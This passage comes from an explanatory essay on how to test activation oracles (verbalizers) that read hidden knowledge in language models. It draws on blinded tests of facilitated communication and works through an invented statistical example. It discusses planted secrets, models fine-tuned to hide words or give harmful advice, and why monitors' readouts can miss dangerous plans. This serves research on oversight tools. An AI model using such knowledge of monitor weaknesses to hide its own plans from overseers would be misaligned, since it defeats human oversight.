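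Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description is a harder test because it removes the original plan from the activation, where it could help or interfere. This failed to change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure may therefore mean that Opus 4.6 stores its plan at another layer or spreads it over several tokens.

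In the experiment that made odd numbers more common by changing "reward" to "penalty", the researchers edited descriptions of a single token, the closing bracket of the tag that contained the reward rule. The prompt stated that rule openly, so the verbalizer could have recovered it from the text. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers found it difficult to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

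As Šekrst and Geld point out, steering cannot show whether it changed a belief about the reward or only a disposition to produce certain numbers.

### Whether planted states are too easy

The most serious objection to this evidence is that planted states may be much easier to read than natural ones. Researchers inject a concept by adding a single direction to the activations at successive tokens. A fine-tuned secret is the only difference between the target and a model the verbalizer has already learned to read. By contrast, an ordinary model's inference about a customer is represented in the same activation as everything else the model is computing.

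Good evidence supports the objection. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Karvonen and colleagues, found that training a model on a narrow topic leaves a clearly readable trace in its activations, often strongest in the first few tokens of a text. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that such training may work much like adding a constant direction. That would explain why the same kind of oracle could detect a faint pirate and name secrets trained into a model, yet fail to detect that a model was missing the dimensions of a swimming pool.

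Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce the trace by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data. Those conversations made up 90 per cent of the data for the Taboo and gender models, and half for the models that gave harmful advice. The oracles still succeeded, so the results don't depend on training the models only on narrow data. But the mixture may have weakened the trace without removing it. Karvonen and colleagues say their results show what oracles can do in "clean, controlled settings".

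The injected pirate direction worked even at a strength that left the text almost unchanged, but it may still have been much larger in the activations than a passing thought would be. Researchers could lower the strength until the verbalizer fails, then compare that threshold with how strongly the same direction appears when a model reads an ordinary sentence about pirates.

Researchers can also test the objection on states that nobody planted but that still have a known answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the misleading hint. A changed answer meant that the hint had caused the mistake, and a judge had to work this out from a description of the activation at the last square.

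Scores for injected concepts and Taboo words kept improving for most of the verbalizers' training. The score for hints stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 steps, and none of the changes to the training method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, no verbalizer could do much better, and success with planted concepts would be a poor guide to how well verbalizers can answer this kind of question.

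Jakkli and colleagues ran a similar test with hints about which answer the user preferred. Their oracle could barely tell which answers the hints had influenced, scoring at most 0.60, where chance is 0.5. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but they tested it on its training examples, so it may only have memorised them.

Defenders of facilitated communication objected that naming a picture was harder than ordinary conversation, so a client might fail the test and still be the author of the messages typed at home. Planted states, by contrast, are probably easier to read than natural ones. A verbalizer that misses a strong planted state is therefore unlikely to be reliable on faint natural ones. Finding the planted state shows that the verbalizer can convey information from the target, but not how faint or complicated that information can be.

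## A blinded test of a readout, worked through with numbers

The main designs that showed who was typing in facilitated communication have counterparts for readouts.

| Test of facilitated communication | Counterpart for a readout | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Screened facilitator: only the client sees the picture | Plant a fact in the target and keep it out of the text, the question and the verbalizer's training | A correct answer that the helper already knew |
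| Different pictures | Give the verbalizer one text to read and an activation from another | Forgetting as the reason for an answer that matches the helper's material |
| False information | Tell the verbalizer or the analyst a wrong fact | Agreement that only reflects what the helper expected |
| Partner with no information | Supply no activation, or one from a model that never learned the fact | Credit for answers the helper can produce alone |
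| Mechanical support | Replace the verbalizer with a small classifier | The helper's general knowledge as the source |
| Another channel, such as picture cards | Ask the target directly | Ignorance of the answer as the reason for a failure |
| Blind judges | Hide the conditions from whoever grades the answers | Expected answers read into vague ones |

The example below combines most of these designs. Its people, models and counts are invented, but a small team could run a test like it on an open model.

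### Two versions of one model

A researcher invents 1,000 people and picks ten cities. She trains version A of a target model on texts that give each person a randomly chosen home city, and version B on the same texts with each person's city changed. Version A learns that Tilda Marrow comes from Bergen, while version B learns that she comes from Lisbon. Every city appears equally often in both versions. The verbalizer is a copy of the original model and was trained to read only that model's activations, so its training gave it no information about Tilda Marrow.

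The researcher gives both versions the words "Tilda Marrow went back to her home city of" and records the activation for the last word. The sentence stops just before the city because a model may not look up a fact until the text calls for it. Since both versions get the same text, recovering that text from the activation doesn't help a verbalizer identify which city a version learned. If language models happen to associate the name with Bergen, both versions will do so.

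The verbalizer then has to choose one of the ten cities. In some runs, but not others, the question includes a note that a colleague believes the answer is Lisbon. The note is right when the activation comes from version B and wrong when it comes from version A.

The mismatched trial combines version A's activation with the Lisbon note. The verbalizer has followed the target if it answers "Bergen", the note if it answers "Lisbon", and neither if it names any of the other eight cities.

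The researcher sets aside 100 people for the test, with one mismatched trial each. She uses the other 900 for practice, which includes choosing the layer and the wording of the question.

The same design can test an analyst. The verbalizer writes a free description without seeing any note. The analyst, who has seen a note, must then name the city from the description. A human analyst will remember Tilda Marrow, so each human analyst should see each person under only one condition. A fresh copy of an AI agent won't remember her, so it doesn't need this restriction.

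### Rules to fix in advance

A readout's accuracy can depend heavily on which layer the activations come from. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models trained to keep a word secret. For Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle's accuracy was 6 per cent with activations from halfway through the model and 41 per cent with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

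The format of the answer matters almost as much. When the oracles wrote freely, nearly all their wrong answers named none of the 20 possible words, but were blank or something like "secret" or "password". Torrielli and colleagues also calculated the probability the oracle gave each of the 20 words and took the most probable as its answer. On Gemma-2-9B this raised accuracy from 22 to 59 per cent with the same activations. The choice of format therefore belongs in the practice stage too. In the invented test, the researcher scores all ten cities this way, which also avoids disputes over blank answers.

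Free descriptions need a grader, and that grader has to be tested first. Jo began the car-wash study with a scorer based on text patterns and rejected it when it disagreed with human labels on 20 of 32 new cases. Jo decided beforehand that the replacement, a language model, had to agree with people at least 95 per cent of the time. It agreed on 62 of 64 cases (97 per cent).

In the invented test, an editor first removes phrases that would reveal the condition, such as "as your colleague believes", from the description. The graders then see the description and the list of cities, but not the version or the note, and pick a city or "none".

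The rules should also cover every possible result. Before running the oracle on unrelated prompts, Jo wrote down that a share of 40 to 60 per cent for "walk" would support a real signal and that 70 per cent or more would suggest a bias. The share was 17 per cent, which neither range covered. In the invented test, the researcher decides that the verbalizer passes if changing the activation makes it name version A's city more often and the increase is significant at the 1 per cent level in a paired test. With any other result it does not pass, and she will report the size of the effect either way.

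### The invented results

Each line of the table covers the same 100 people. For Tilda Marrow, version A's city is Bergen and version B's is Lisbon.

| Source of the activation | Note | Named A's city | Named B's city | Named another city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | None | 38 | 7 | 55 |
| Version A | B's city (wrong) | 27 | 52 | 21 |
| Version B | B's city (right) | 2 | 81 | 17 |
| Original model | B's city | 3 | 72 | 25 |
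| No activation | B's city | 2 | 79 | 19 |

Nearly all of the 81 correct answers with version B and a correct note could have come from the note, because the verbalizer named the same city 79 times with the note but no activation. Ordinary use often resembles this condition, since the analyst already has a good idea of the answer.

The mismatched trials are more informative. There, 27 answers followed the target, 52 followed the note and 21 followed neither.

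Some of the 27 are probably lucky guesses. The eight cities that nobody had suggested received 21 answers between them, or about 2.6 each. A blind guess is equally likely to land on any of the ten cities, so the researcher subtracts 2.6 from both the target's count and the note's count. That leaves about 24 answers that came from the target and 49 that came from the note. The other 26 or so were guesses. Subtracting ten because there are ten possible answers would be wrong, since it assumes the verbalizer guessed every time.

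This correction works on average even if the verbalizer has a favourite city, because the researcher assigned the cities at random and used each one equally often. She should still publish a grid of planted cities against named ones. Blasi Núñez and colleagues made such a grid for secret words and found that 40 per cent of one model family's descriptions mentioned "book" when the secret was something else.

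Counting successes by type of item can also be revealing. *Controlled Studies* reports that 10 of the 11 correct responses in Cabay's 1994 test of facilitated communication were to blank cards, so the success rate is poor evidence that anyone was naming things.

### A paired test and an interval

To find out whether the activation makes a difference, the researcher compares two runs for each person. Both have the same text, question and note, but one uses version A's activation and the other uses version B's. The verbalizer outputs version A's city 27 times with version A's activation and twice with version B's.

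Suppose it named version A's city in both runs for one person and in neither run for 72 others. The answers for these 73 people provide no evidence either way. This leaves 26 people for whom it named the city only with version A's activation and one for whom it did so only with version B's. If the activation made no difference, each of these 27 people would be equally likely to fall into either group, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 1 would happen about once in 2.4 million attempts.

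This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues also used to compare verbalizers with a model that had only the text. A common approximation uses

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (26 − 1)² / 27 = 23.1

where *b* and *c* are the two counts of people whose answers differed. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 per cent level.

The exact test can be too strict in a small pilot. For a split of 9 to 2, it gives a probability of 0.065. The mid-p version, which counts the observed split at half weight, gives 0.039. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version over the exact test. A researcher has to choose between them before seeing the split, because the choice can determine whether the result falls below the usual 0.05 threshold, as it does here.

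The size of the effect is 27 − 2 = 25 percentage points. Its standard error, with *n* people, is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(27 − 6.25) / 100 = 0.046

so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 16 to 34 points.

This invented verbalizer passes, since some of its answers clearly came from the target. But when the target and the note disagreed, its answers matched the note about twice as often as the target. An analyst who includes a theory in the question would often get that theory back.

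### Checking that the test can be passed

As a positive control, the researcher trains a simple probe on the 900 practice people and runs it on version A's activations for the 100 test people. The probe identifies the right city 66 times, and version A completes the sentence correctly 94 times. The city is therefore in the activations, at least for most people. After correction for guessing, the probe scores about 62 and the verbalizer without a note scores about 31, so the verbalizer reported roughly half of what the probe could read.

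If the probe had not succeeded, a failure by the verbalizer would have been hard to interpret. If only the verbalizer had succeeded, the probe would probably have been too weak or had too few examples.

Probes can also pass for the wrong reason. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva found that probes could identify almost perfectly which word a model was hiding, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. They point out that activations from the same models appeared in both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore have recognised the model instead of detecting the word. In the invented test, each version has information about people from all ten cities, so recognising the version doesn't help.

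In one of the two negative controls, the researcher left the placeholders in the verbalizer's prompt untouched, to see what the verbalizer would produce from the question and note alone. In the other, the verbalizer received the original model's activation for the same sentence. This control is more realistic because the activation resembles what the verbalizer learned to read but contains nothing about where Tilda Marrow comes from. The verbalizer named version A's city twice in one control and three times in the other, about as often as guessing would.

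### When there are no successes

Suppose the verbalizer had never named version A's city in the 100 mismatched trials. Its true success rate might still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a *p* of about 0.03. For *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is roughly

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. It also warns that observing no harm doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and asks how thoroughly anyone looked.

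The rule assumes independent trials. If the 180 blinded trials at the O.D. Heck Center had been independent, the absence of a clear success would limit the true rate to about 1.7 per cent. But those trials involved only 12 residents. If the question is how many people like them could pass a message, the sample size is 12, and no successes among 12 people is compatible with a true proportion of up to 22 per cent. (The exact formula is better than 3/n for so small a sample.)

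### Six thousand samples from twenty models

Repeated trials on one model have the same weakness. In the extreme case, a researcher asks the same question about the same activation 100 times, and a verbalizer that always gives its most probable answer gives the same answer every time. Changing the prompt helps only a little if every prompt concerns the same planted secret.

Torrielli and colleagues had 6,000 samples for each oracle. They used 20 target models with one secret word each, gave each target 100 prompts, and asked the oracle three questions for each prompt. Accuracy varied widely between words. When the researchers took the most common of 20 sampled answers, the oracle for Qwen3-8B was right 83 per cent of the time for "moon" and 12 per cent for "rock".

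That oracle's average accuracy was 40 per cent. If all 6,000 samples were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 39 to 41 per cent. Using the 20 words as the units of analysis widens it to about 31 to 50 per cent. The 6,000 samples are about as informative as 111 independent ones for estimating how well the oracle would do on a new secret word.

Torrielli and colleagues checked their comparisons by resampling whole words, and the ranking of their methods almost always stayed the same. This makes sense, because every method was tested on the same easy and difficult words. Jo took a similar precaution. On passages that mentioned both options, the oracle answered "walk" 52 times and "drive" 20 times, but these answers came from only 22 transcripts, so Jo compared the majority answer in each transcript.

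In the invented test, all 100 people share the same pair of training runs, so the interval of 16 to 34 points applies to other people those two versions learned about and may not apply to another pair of models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that interpretability results on models with planted behaviours depend strongly on how researchers trained the models. It uses 240 oracle readouts per model, and two judges score each readout independently, but all the readouts of one model are still evidence about one training run.

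A better plan would be to train ten pairs of versions, preferably by more than one method, and test ten people on each. If the activation made no difference, all ten pairs would favour the same side only 2 times in 1,024. With five pairs, even a unanimous result would happen by chance 2 times in 32, or about 6 per cent of the time, so a test based only on the direction of the effect in each pair could never reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

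### Where the comparison fails

In some ways a verbalizer is easier to test than a facilitator. Facilitators remember earlier trials, see reflections and may work out what the tester is looking for. A researcher can ask a verbalizer about Tilda Marrow with a right note, a wrong note and no note, starting it in the same state each time so that no run affects another. But hiding the input text from a verbalizer doesn't fully blind it, because the activation still carries traces of that text.

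The tally also assigns each answer to one source, although the activation may supply only part of the information. Faure and colleagues claimed shared authorship for the boy whose finger movements they measured, and it is a real possibility for readouts too. An activation might indicate only that Tilda Marrow comes from Norway. If Bergen and Oslo are both on the list, the verbalizer would pick the wrong one half the time, and the tally would count "Oslo" as following neither source. The correction for guessing would then treat a near miss as a blind guess. A grid comparing planted cities with named cities could reveal this, because "Oslo" would turn up more often for people from Bergen than for people from Lisbon.

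A larger difference is that nobody has an answer key for the beliefs a model forms in ordinary use, such as a suspicion that a customer is lying. Li and colleagues suggest testing knowledge that only the target has because it was trained on more recent data. A verbalizer built from an older model couldn't have learned about recent events, so researchers could check its readouts against facts that nobody had planted. This test would be more natural, but it would still cover only facts about the world, not suspicions or intentions.

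When facilitated communication failed a blinded test, the failure answered the practical question of whether to trust the messages. People who monitor AI systems often want to know something different, whether a model has a dangerous secret or plan, and an empty readout should not reassure them. Some of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles usually failed to name a hidden word that a probe could still find inside them. When the researchers removed the effects of such an oracle's training from a few of its middle layers, the word became more probable as an answer.
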